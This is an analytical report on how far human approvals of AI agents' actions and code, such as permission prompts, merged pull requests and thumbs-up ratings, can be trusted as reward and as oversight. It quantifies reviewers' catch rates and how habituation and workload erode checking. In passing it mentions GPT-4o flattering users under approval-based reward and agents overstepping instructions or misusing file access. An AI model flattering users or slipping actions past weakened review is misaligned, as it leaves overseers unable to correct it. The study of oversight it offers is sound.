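# How reliable user approval is as a training and trust signal

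## What an approval records and how it is used

An approval is any recorded act by which a person lets an AI system's output or action stand, such as clicking "yes", merging a code change, accepting a suggestion or giving a thumbs-up. Developers train models on these records, and users and companies also use them to decide how much a system may do without supervision.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that asks the user before running each command. (An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run programs.) A developer might get the fiftieth such request of a session, to run `python3 setup.py`, and click yes. The log entry is the same whether the developer read the setup script first or was busy with email. According to Anthropic's documentation, the entry records the time, the name of the tool, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and where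 the decision came from. No field records whether anyone read the request, and the entry omits the text of the command unless someone has switched on extra detail.

Fifty approval requests in a session is realistic. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single job, such as reworking a login module, can trigger dozens of approval requests, and that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask for approval while the agent runs. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 14, 2026, an automated check has replaced these requests by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so in the example, either the developer or their employer chose to keep the requests.

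### The kinds of approval

Six kinds of approval turn up in records, and in half of them nobody put a question to the person.

| Kind | Question to the person | What the log typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | May the agent take this action? | Accept or reject, the tool, the time, the source of the decision |
| Merged pull request | Should this change go into the project? | The merge, its time, any comments or requests for changes |
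| Accepted suggestion | None; text appears and a key inserts it | Shown, and accepted or not |
| Thumbs-up | Was this answer good? | The rating, attached to the answer |
| Edit left in place | None | Whether the agent's code is still there later |
| Absence of complaint | None | Whether an unhappy message followed |

In a permission prompt, an agent asks the user to allow one specific action. In Claude Code, the user can also answer "yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow-rule, a standing permission for a class of actions. In ordinary interactive use, the log records later actions that match the rule as automatic decisions. In sessions that a script runs, it records them under the same "user" source as the original click, so one click can show up as hundreds of user approvals. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page lists the same set of sources for the log of Cowork, another Anthropic agent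 product.

A pull request is a proposed code change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into a project. Merging is a more serious decision than answering a prompt, and it can leave a much fuller record because reviewers can comment and ask for changes, though they don't always do so. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approvals rose and comments fell as the same reviewers worked through more pull requests from agents. A merge without a comment, question or edit is a silent approval, and it's about as informative as a click. The dashboards that managers see show even less. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* lists merge counts and the median time to merge, which combines time spent reading with time spent waiting in a queue.

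Some code editors suggest what a developer will type next, and the developer either presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. GitHub reports the percentage of displayed suggestions that developers accept. Acceptance is easy to log, but logging a rejection requires a rule about when to stop waiting. In the training toolkit experiment described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the developer makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it, and one who accepts at a glance is recorded as approving.

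A thumbs-up is the only kind of approval that explicitly rates quality, but a person may give one because the answer was correct or because it was pleasant to read.

Some signals of approval, such as edits left in place and the absence of complaints, don't require users to do anything. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by the AI code editor company Cursor, describes using such signals. It reports that in a test of a new version of Composer, Cursor's coding model, agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less. An edit can persist because it's good or because nobody has opened the file since, and a user who doesn't complain may be satisfied or may have given up. Still, these signals have an advantage over a click, because users have no prompt to dismiss and code that stays in a project for weeks has at least had the chance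 to fail.

### Approval as a training signal and as a trust signal

When developers train on approvals, they usually turn them into reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Glenn K. Lockwood describes the pattern in three steps: the model produces a response, something scores the response, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score higher. This method needs a source of scores but no written correct answers, and approvals are plentiful and easy to collect.

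Cursor's suggestion feature, Tab, is a clear case. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how accepting or ignoring a suggestion becomes a number. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

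0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. The reward in actual use is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things. But the only fact about the developer in this simple version is p, the chance of a press of the Tab key. Whether the code works comes in only so far as it affects that.

Developers can also use approvals as labels that mark stored examples as good or bad. A common method is to train a second model to predict the labels and then use its predictions as the reward. Developers can also use labels for testing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, drawn from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A test set built this way omits any such action that an employee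 approved and nobody flagged later.

Companies now train on user approval quickly and on a large scale. Daily Dose of DS, a publisher of machine-learning courses, says Cursor turns kept edits and dissatisfied messages into reward when training Composer, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that on April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on interaction data, including feedback, from users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ Copilot plans unless they opt out. Training on approval can also go wrong publicly. In 2025, a reward based partly on thumbs-up clicks helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

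As a trust signal, an approval justifies fewer checks. The "don't ask again" button is the smallest example, since one yes covers every later action of the same class. Companies use approvals similarly in aggregate. GitHub tells managers that the acceptance rate helps them see whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted". Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a guide to the logs of OpenAI's coding agent, recommends the logs for compliance, as a way for an organisation to prove that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or an "explicit human click". The logs may well prove that, but this would not establish whether requiring a click stopped any commands, which an auditor presumably wants to know.

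Careless approvals affect training and trust decisions differently. One thoughtless press of Tab among 400 million requests has almost no effect on training. Training suffers when many people approve the same fault, because it then rewards that fault. A trust decision can depend on very few approvals, sometimes one, so a single careless approval may allow a whole class of actions.

Approval is also sometimes used both to train a model and to show that the training worked. To support its case for training on user data, GitHub pointed to higher acceptance rates after it had tried the method with data from Microsoft employees, The Decoder reports. People should accept more of a model's suggestions when it has been trained on what people accept, so a rise in acceptance is rather weak evidence that the code got better.

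### Three states behind the same record

An entry marked "accept" can come from a person who examined the item and judged it good, from one who didn't examine it, or from one who examined it but wasn't able to judge it. Careful review here means approving an item after looking closely enough that a serious fault could have changed the answer. A reflexive approval is given with little or no examination, to clear the request.

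Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, so the first is probably too high and the last too low.

Less attention goes to cases where users can't judge what they are approving, such as the `python3 setup.py` prompt described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything inside the script. Even if the developer studied the prompt for five minutes, this would not be a careful review in the sense above, because nothing on the screen could have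 changed the answer.

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action; some reports fit both descriptions. The ratio is weak evidence about ordinary work, since these are cases that somebody thought worth publishing. The 80 are also extreme cases of not examining actions, since they include people who had switched the prompts off altogether, which is a more deliberate choice than clicking through them.

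An unexamined approval and an uninformed one are about equally poor evidence of quality, but they need different fixes. If people aren't looking, the obvious thing to try is asking less often, so that each request has a chance of getting some attention. A fuller description won't help someone who doesn't read it. If people look but can't tell whether to approve, reminders and enforced pauses only waste their time. They need to see what the command will do, or someone better placed has to decide. Zhong and colleagues, for example, built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes aside and lists the affected files before the user commits to anything.

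A company that misdiagnoses why users approve prompts quickly can fail to notice that its fix didn't work. Suppose it finds that approvals take two seconds on average and adds a ten-second delay. If the prompts were unreadable to begin with, users will give the same approvals ten seconds later, but the log will make it look as if they reviewed the prompts much more carefully.

In practice, one state can lead to the other. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to always allow. That seems fairly sensible, since a person who has learned that reading never helps has little reason to keep reading. Restoring attention without also making the prompts more informative would then not last.

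Asking reviewers whether their approval was informed is not a reliable check either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the gap is only suggestive. But one interviewee also recalled approving an action and then watching the agent do something they hadn't expected, and the decision must have felt informed when they made it.

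### Habituation and automation complacency

People who start out examining requests often stop. One reason is habituation, the fading of attention to a request that has come up many times without consequence. The idea reached software through research on security warnings, such as those a browser shows before it opens a suspicious site. Salerno and colleagues recount that this research found repeated exposure can reduce attention, and that studies of Android phones found people paid limited attention to app permissions and often did not understand them.

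Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. The term comes from research on people who monitor machines, with pilots watching an autopilot as the standard example. That research distinguishes appropriate reliance from misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, and disuse, which is neglecting a machine that would help. Checking less is therefore a mistake only when the system isn't reliable enough to justify it.

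One interviewee in the same study described both habituation and complacency. The interviewee eventually "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar permissions, which is habituation to the prompts. The same person also paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, as did 31.8% of those surveyed, which is closer to complacency. If a new and worse agent is placed behind the same prompts, a complacent user who hears about the change has a reason to start checking again, but a habituated user may keep clicking because the prompts look the same. Engineers tend to call both problems "approval fatigue", which doesn't help much in choosing a remedy.

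Anyone who holds a store of approvals has five jobs to do, in order. The first is to calculate how informative an approval could be about quality, given how often reviewers catch faults and how many faults there are. The second is to measure how carefully reviewers actually check. The third is to improve the requests so that future approvals are more informative, and the fourth is to correct the approvals already on file. The fifth is to use the approvals to train a model or to let an agent work with fewer checks, which is reasonable only after the other four are done.

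## How much an approval tells you about quality

The calculation needs three rates. The bad-item rate, b, is the share of submitted items that are bad, meaning that a competent, fully informed reviewer would reject them. The catch rate, c, is the share of bad items that reviewers actually reject. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of good items that reviewers reject. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for medical tests, with a positive result in place of a rejection. They call c the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity, and much of what they know about imperfect tests also applies to reviewers.

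### What one approval is worth

Suppose an agent submits 10,000 items, 5% of them bad, and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the good ones. They then approve 9,405 of the 9,500 good items. The number of bad items they approve depends on their catch rate. In an Anthropic experiment that showed paid testers a dangerous command, the catch rate was 13.6%. At that rate, reviewers would reject 68 of the 500 bad items and approve 432, so about 4.4% of approved items would be bad, compared with 5% if there were no review. If reviewers caught 90% of bad items, they would approve only 50, and about 0.5% of approved items would be bad.

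Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the general result. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the chance that an item is good divided by the chance that it is bad. Before review, the odds are (1 − b)/b. Reviewers approve a good item with probability 1 − f and a bad one with probability 1 − c. So a share (1 − b)(1 − f) of all items is good and approved, and a share b(1 − c) is bad and approved. Dividing one share by the other gives

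odds that an approved item is good = (1 − b)/b × (1 − f)/(1 − c).

An approval therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − f)/(1 − c). In the example, the odds start at 19 to 1. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the multiplier is 0.99/0.864, or about 1.15, and the odds rise to about 22 to 1. With a catch rate of 90%, the multiplier is 9.9 and the odds rise to 188 to 1.

An approval's value as evidence depends almost entirely on c. Cutting f from 1% to zero raises the multiplier by about 1%, while raising c from 90% to 95% doubles it. If c equals f, the multiplier is 1 and an approval is no evidence of quality. This happens when someone approves everything, since both rates are then zero. It also happens when someone rejects one item in ten at random, although the rejections make that person look much more careful.

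Companies rarely know how often their human reviewers approve bad work or reject good work. Anthropic measured both error rates for Claude Code's automated check, which missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping in its test set and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. If those rates held elsewhere, an approval from the check would multiply the odds that an action is acceptable by about 5.9, cutting a 5% chance of a bad action to 0.9%. The multiplier is rough because the 17% comes from a small sample.

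### What an approval rate leaves open

Someone who holds only a log knows the rejection rate, r, which mixes all three quantities:

r = bc + (1 − b)f.

The bc term is the bad items that reviewers caught, and the rest is good items that they misjudged. This equation alone can't determine all three unknowns.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the rejection rate r is 3%. If we assume for now that users never reject a good request, that rate is still consistent with very different levels of quality. If users reject every bad request, 3% of requests are bad and everything they approve is good. If they reject only 13.6% of bad requests, then 22% of requests are bad (0.03/0.136), and so are about a fifth of those they approve.

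False rejections complicate things further. Solving the equation for b gives

b = (r − f)/(c − f),

which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. For a rejection rate of 3%, it gives these bad-item rates:

| False-rejection rate | b if c = 13.6% | b if c = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
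| 3% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row every rejection is a mistake, and the agent has done nothing wrong.

Corrections of this size occur in real data. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes a survey of dogs in Egypt in which 3.8% tested positive for a bacterial infection. The tests detected only 28.1% of infected dogs and gave almost no false positives, so the true infection rate was 13.2%.

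A correction can also be too imprecise to use. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected an HIV rate among pregnant women from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's false-alarm rate, which earlier researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people. Anyone correcting a 3% rejection rate has the same problem, because r − f is the difference between two small numbers.

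The 22% isn't a realistic estimate of how often Claude Code asks to do something bad, because the 13.6% comes from clearly dangerous commands in a paid study, and Anthropic thinks most real prompts are for safe, routine commands. But the approval rate doesn't rule out 22%. It does limit f, the share of good items that reviewers reject. As long as reviewers reject bad items more often than good ones, the overall rejection rate r must lie between f and c, the share of bad items they reject. Users who reject 3% of requests therefore can't be wrongly rejecting more than 3% of the good ones.

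Perfect reviewers would approve 97% of requests if 97% were good, so a 97% approval rate alone doesn't support Anthropic's suggestion that many users are clicking reflexively. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is better evidence because it suggests that the same users can be critical, but a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command does. Of the three pieces of evidence, the experiment with paid testers is the strongest, because Anthropic knew which commands were bad.

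Changes in an approval rate are just as ambiguous. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. If users caught every bad request both times, a rise from 93% to 97% would mean that bad requests fell from 7% to 3%. If bad requests stayed at 7%, the same rise would mean that the catch rate fell from 100% to 43%. The two figures may also cover different users or different mixes of prompts. Approval rates can rise without any gain in quality. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. That lowers both c and f, which raises the approval rate even though users catch a smaller share of bad requests.

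### Not looking, and looking without finding

If a reflexive approval never catches anything, the catch rate is a product:

c = share of reviews that are careful × catch rate of a careful review.

A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that 13.6% of reviewers look and always find the fault. It could equally mean that everybody looks and 13.6% find it, or that 37% look and 37% of those find it. (Uninformative prompts, such as the one for `setup.py`, lower the second factor in practice, since an observer sees only that the person looked.)

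In at least one experiment, the second factor was clearly the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the required checks didn't reveal. The researchers followed what happened in 71 of these:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant checked beyond the required test | 65 |
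| The checks addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Those checks produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Participant then fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. If a fix counts as a catch, participants looked for faults in roughly 92% of cases and found them in roughly 43% of those. Many of the failed checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it totalled a customer's bill. The code would pass a test with a cancelled charge, and only a test with a refund would reveal the fault.

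The 92% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, since the participants wore eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory and knew that the required checks covered only basic functionality. But a company that measured only whether its reviewers ran extra checks would have greatly overestimated their catch rate.

### Why a rejection usually tells you more

By the same reasoning as for approvals, a rejection multiplies the odds that an item is *bad* by c/f. With c at 13.6% and f at 1%, that is a factor of 13.6, whereas an approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by only 1.15. In the example with 5% bad items, an approval lowers the chance that an item is bad to 4.4%, and a rejection raises it to 42%. Inattentive people approve good and bad items alike, but they seldom reject anything without a reason. Habibzadeh makes the same point about medical tests with few false alarms, where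 a positive result is informative but a negative one isn't very helpful.

If c is greater than f, a rejection is stronger evidence than an approval exactly when c + f is less than 1, meaning that reviewers miss a larger share of the bad items than they wrongly reject of the good ones. Permission prompts almost certainly meet this condition, because f is at most 3% and users are very unlikely to catch 97% of bad commands.

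Approval of a plan may be stronger evidence about its quality than rejection. If 10% of Claude's plans were bad and users caught 90% of those, they would also have to reject a third of the good plans to reach the reported 39% rejection rate. A rejection would then multiply the odds that a plan is bad by 2.7, while an approval would multiply the odds that it is good by 6.7. Many of the good plans would be rejected over taste, such as a preference for a different library. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight and recommends also reviewing individual cases.

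An approval is almost no evidence of quality if the reviewer approves good and bad items almost equally often. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) discusses a shoulder test that is positive in 66% of people with a certain injury and in 64% of people without it, so a positive result raises the odds of injury by about 3%.

Even when a rejection is strong evidence that an item is bad, the rejected item may well be good. In the example with a 13.6% catch rate, reviewers reject 163 items, and 95 of them are good. The share of rejected items that are good rises as the agent improves. If only 0.5% of the agent's items were bad, about 94% of the items these reviewers rejected would be good. Anyone who plans to use rejections as labels for bad work should probably have someone check a sample of them first.

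One problem is that people disagree about what is bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured how far reviewers agreed on whether 125 agent actions were risky, and found agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An action that one person correctly rejects can therefore be a false rejection by another person's standard, so b, c and f all depend on whose standard one adopts.

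### Runs of approvals

A company may want to rely on the fact that a user approved an agent's last 300 actions without a single rejection. Assume that f is zero and that each review is independent of the others. The reviewer then rejects any given item with probability bc, and the chance of no rejection in n items is (1 − bc)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on b is the value at which this chance is 5%. If b were any higher, so clean a run would occur less than one time in twenty. For long runs, the bound is about

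3/(cn),

because (1 − bc)ⁿ is close to e^(−bcn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

Under perfect review, c is 1 and the bound is 3/n, so 300 approvals in a row put b below 1%. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the same 300 approvals put b below about 7%, and reaching 1% would take about 2,200. False rejections don't invalidate the bound, since they only make clean runs rarer.

Veterinary authorities use the same calculation when they declare a region free from a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review the methods and describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Vets can usually assume there are no false alarms because they investigate every positive result. They also start with an estimate of the catch rate, which is the share of infected animals the test detects. Without an estimate of the catch rate, a run of approvals puts no bound on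 b.

An unbroken run of approvals is evidence about the reviewer as well as the items. Someone who wrongly rejects 1% of good items has only about a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row, even if all 300 are good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is known to err, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing. The conclusion holds for long enough runs. If 5% of items are bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of them has about a one in a million chance of approving 300 items in a row. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% has a 13% chance, so a run of 300 approvals isn't enough to tell a poor reviewer from someone who isn't reviewing at all.

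### When the catch rate varies or reviews are not independent

All of this assumes that c is the same for every item and that reviews are independent of each other. Neither assumption is quite true, and the resulting errors mostly make approvals look like better evidence of quality than they are.

Catch rates vary with the kind of fault. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden fault in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% at another. If an agent's bad items were split evenly between these two kinds, users would catch about 42% of them, but nearly four-fifths of those they missed would be of the harder kind. A catch rate measured on obvious faults is therefore a poor guide to the faults that remain in approved work.

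Variation of this sort also limits the value of a second opinion. If 5% of items are bad and reviewers catch 90% of those and wrongly reject 1% of good items, an approved item has about a 0.5% chance of being bad. A second, independent approval lowers that to about 0.05%. But reviewers might all miss the same 10% of bad items, for example because the fault is inside a script that the prompt doesn't display. The second reviewer then approves every bad item that the first one did, and the chance stays at about 0.5% however many people approve.

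Agreement can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for police line-ups, starting from even odds that the suspect is guilty. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased so that witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, each additional identification mainly raises the probability that the line-up was biased.

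A reviewer who approves everything unread is the equivalent of a biased line-up. If there is even a 5% chance that the reviewer does this, a clean run of any length has at least a 5% chance of occurring, however bad the agent is. There is then no 95% bound on b, whether the run is 300 approvals or 10,000. Evidence that the reviewer sometimes catches a fault can restore the bound.

With milder dependence, a run of approvals counts as fewer independent ones. Statisticians who sample animals from herds adjust for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives it as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of animals per herd and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are. If we treat sessions as herds and approvals as animals, 300 approvals from six sessions of 50, with a modest ρ of 0.1, have a design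 effect of 5.9 and count as about 51 independent approvals. The formula is only a rough guide for runs with no rejections, but it gives an idea of how much repeated approvals in one session can overstate the evidence.

The catch rate can also change during a run, in which case cn in the bound becomes the sum of the catch rates for the individual reviews. If a reviewer checks the first 50 items with a 90% catch rate and approves the next 250 without checking them, the sum is 45 and the bound is 6.7%. Assuming a 90% catch rate throughout would give a bound of 1.1%.

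## Why approvals lose value as reviewers come to trust a system

People probably check AI systems less as they get used to them. They then catch a smaller share of the errors, so each new approval is weaker evidence that the work is correct. The field evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because the systems were improving over the same months. Reviewers who stayed just as careful would also approve more and complain less as a system got better.

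### More approvals and fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* offers the most direct evidence. The study follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public GitHub projects between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

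The researchers also divided the reviews into tenths by experience. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. This gap is larger than the one between halves mostly because it compares points that are further apart. The first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, nearly the same as the result for halves. The difference between halves is also safer to quote, because the last tenth may contain only the heaviest reviewers, who may have approved more all along. This would be the case if the researchers cut the tenths by raw review number, which their description allows.

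Over the same tenths, inline comments (those attached to particular lines of code) fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers think this points to habituation, because reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were good would approve more but inspect just as closely.

One problem with this inference is that approvals and comments aren't separate measurements. A review in this dataset ends in an approval, a request for changes or just a comment. The share ending in something other than approval fell from 72.1% in the first tenth of reviews to 57.6% in the last, a relative drop of 20%. If approvals carried no inline comments and other reviews carried as many as before, comments would have fallen by 20% for that reason alone. Some approvals do carry comments, so this only roughly matches the actual fall of 22%. But the fall in comments adds little to the evidence from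 the rise in approvals.

Better code would also produce this pattern. If reviewers comment on every problem they notice and agents make 22% fewer mistakes, comments fall by 22% with no change in attention. The agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the agents' code quality. They did check that pull requests weren't getting smaller, but an agent can improve without writing shorter changes.

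The study's best control is human-written code. In the same projects, reviewers' approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while their approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but the two rates would also diverge if the agents were improving.

The researchers also fitted a model to each reviewer in which both experience and calendar date could affect approval, and found that experience mattered while the date hardly did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

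The study shows that the same people approved agents' work more often, by about seven percentage points, as they reviewed more of it. It doesn't show whether they caught a smaller share of the bad items, which determines the value of an approval. If the agents improved and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, an approval was as strong evidence in July as in January.

### When the work doubles

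The evidence on workload is better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

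| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their silent approvals, those without comments, roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention to give and to have approved the remaining pull requests silently. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved silently rose from roughly 56% to 70%. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so almost none of this would have been visible in the merge records alone.

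A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others. Overload therefore explains the missing comments better than habituation to agents does.

The quality of merged code didn't visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because a lot of badly broken code would have led to more reverts.

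A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about reviewing, because it could stay flat while reviewers caught a smaller share of bad items, if there were fewer bad items to catch. The share of all items that are both bad and approved is b(1 − c), where b is the bad-item rate and c is the catch rate. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, the share of bad items that got through would rise from 40% to 70%, and b would have to fall by 43% to keep b(1 − c) constant. That may be roughly what happened, since the models improved and automated reviewers may have removed faults before anyone approved the code. Alternatively, human comments may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts.

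More worryingly, the faults may exist without anyone having found them. People have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and those who read less code will notice fewer faults. He et al. also point out that counting reverts and quick fixes misses incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Their test for follow-up fixes is coarse because they had no data on which files each fix changed.

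### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

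This is plausible, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of oversight. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer refuse a step at the prompt and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if nobody watched more closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching faults. In a sample that Anthropic had Claude classify, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

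The comparison also mixes changes in individual users' behavior with differences between users. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February was averaging about five a day. Users that active may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic notes that the product required users to approve each action by default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

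Many of experienced users' decisions no longer appear as approvals. In sessions on full auto-approve, users interrupt the system instead of approving individual actions. The remaining approvals come disproportionately from newer users and from sessions in which people chose to keep the prompts.

Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, since people were reporting their own carelessness. A few became more cautious, including an interviewee who did so after reading "horror stories" about agents. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts and social media, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general.

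The same survey suggests that people stay more careful with some requests than others. 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, a person's approval of a deletion is better evidence than the same person's approval of a routine file read on the same day.

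### Why checking declines

Habituation needs only repetition, and it can apparently set in within a single session. The software vendor Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the catch rate fell from roughly 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may have contributed to the drop.

Learned trust, which underlies automation complacency, can extend far beyond routine commands. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis, and the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched a random choice at most about half the time.

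That trial measured deference at one point in time, so it isn't evidence that deference grows. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But their acceptance is very weak evidence of which option they would have chosen on their own, and a developer who trained on it as a record of expert preference would largely be training on the agent's random assignments.

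A heavier workload reduces checking even when trust and attention are unchanged, because reviewers have less time for each item. Deadlines have the same effect. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. Unlike habituation, this effect should reverse when the workload falls. A company could test for it by comparing how much the same reviewers check in busy and quiet weeks.

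Loss of skill is the mechanism with the least evidence. Reviewers who no longer write code may get worse at finding faults in it. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate its output, according to a paper cited by He and colleagues. Neither source measures a decline in experienced reviewers. If reviewers do lose skill, a careful review will catch fewer faults, and asking people to look harder won't fix that.

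Another mechanism is the prevalence effect, known from research on visual search: people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage scans. The share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. If this carries over to reviewing, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's faults as it improves, even if they are not bored, overworked or out of practice.

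### Poorer discrimination or a higher threshold

A fall in the catch rate can mean that reviewers have become worse at telling bad items from good ones, or that they need more convincing before they reject anything. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, separates these two explanations.

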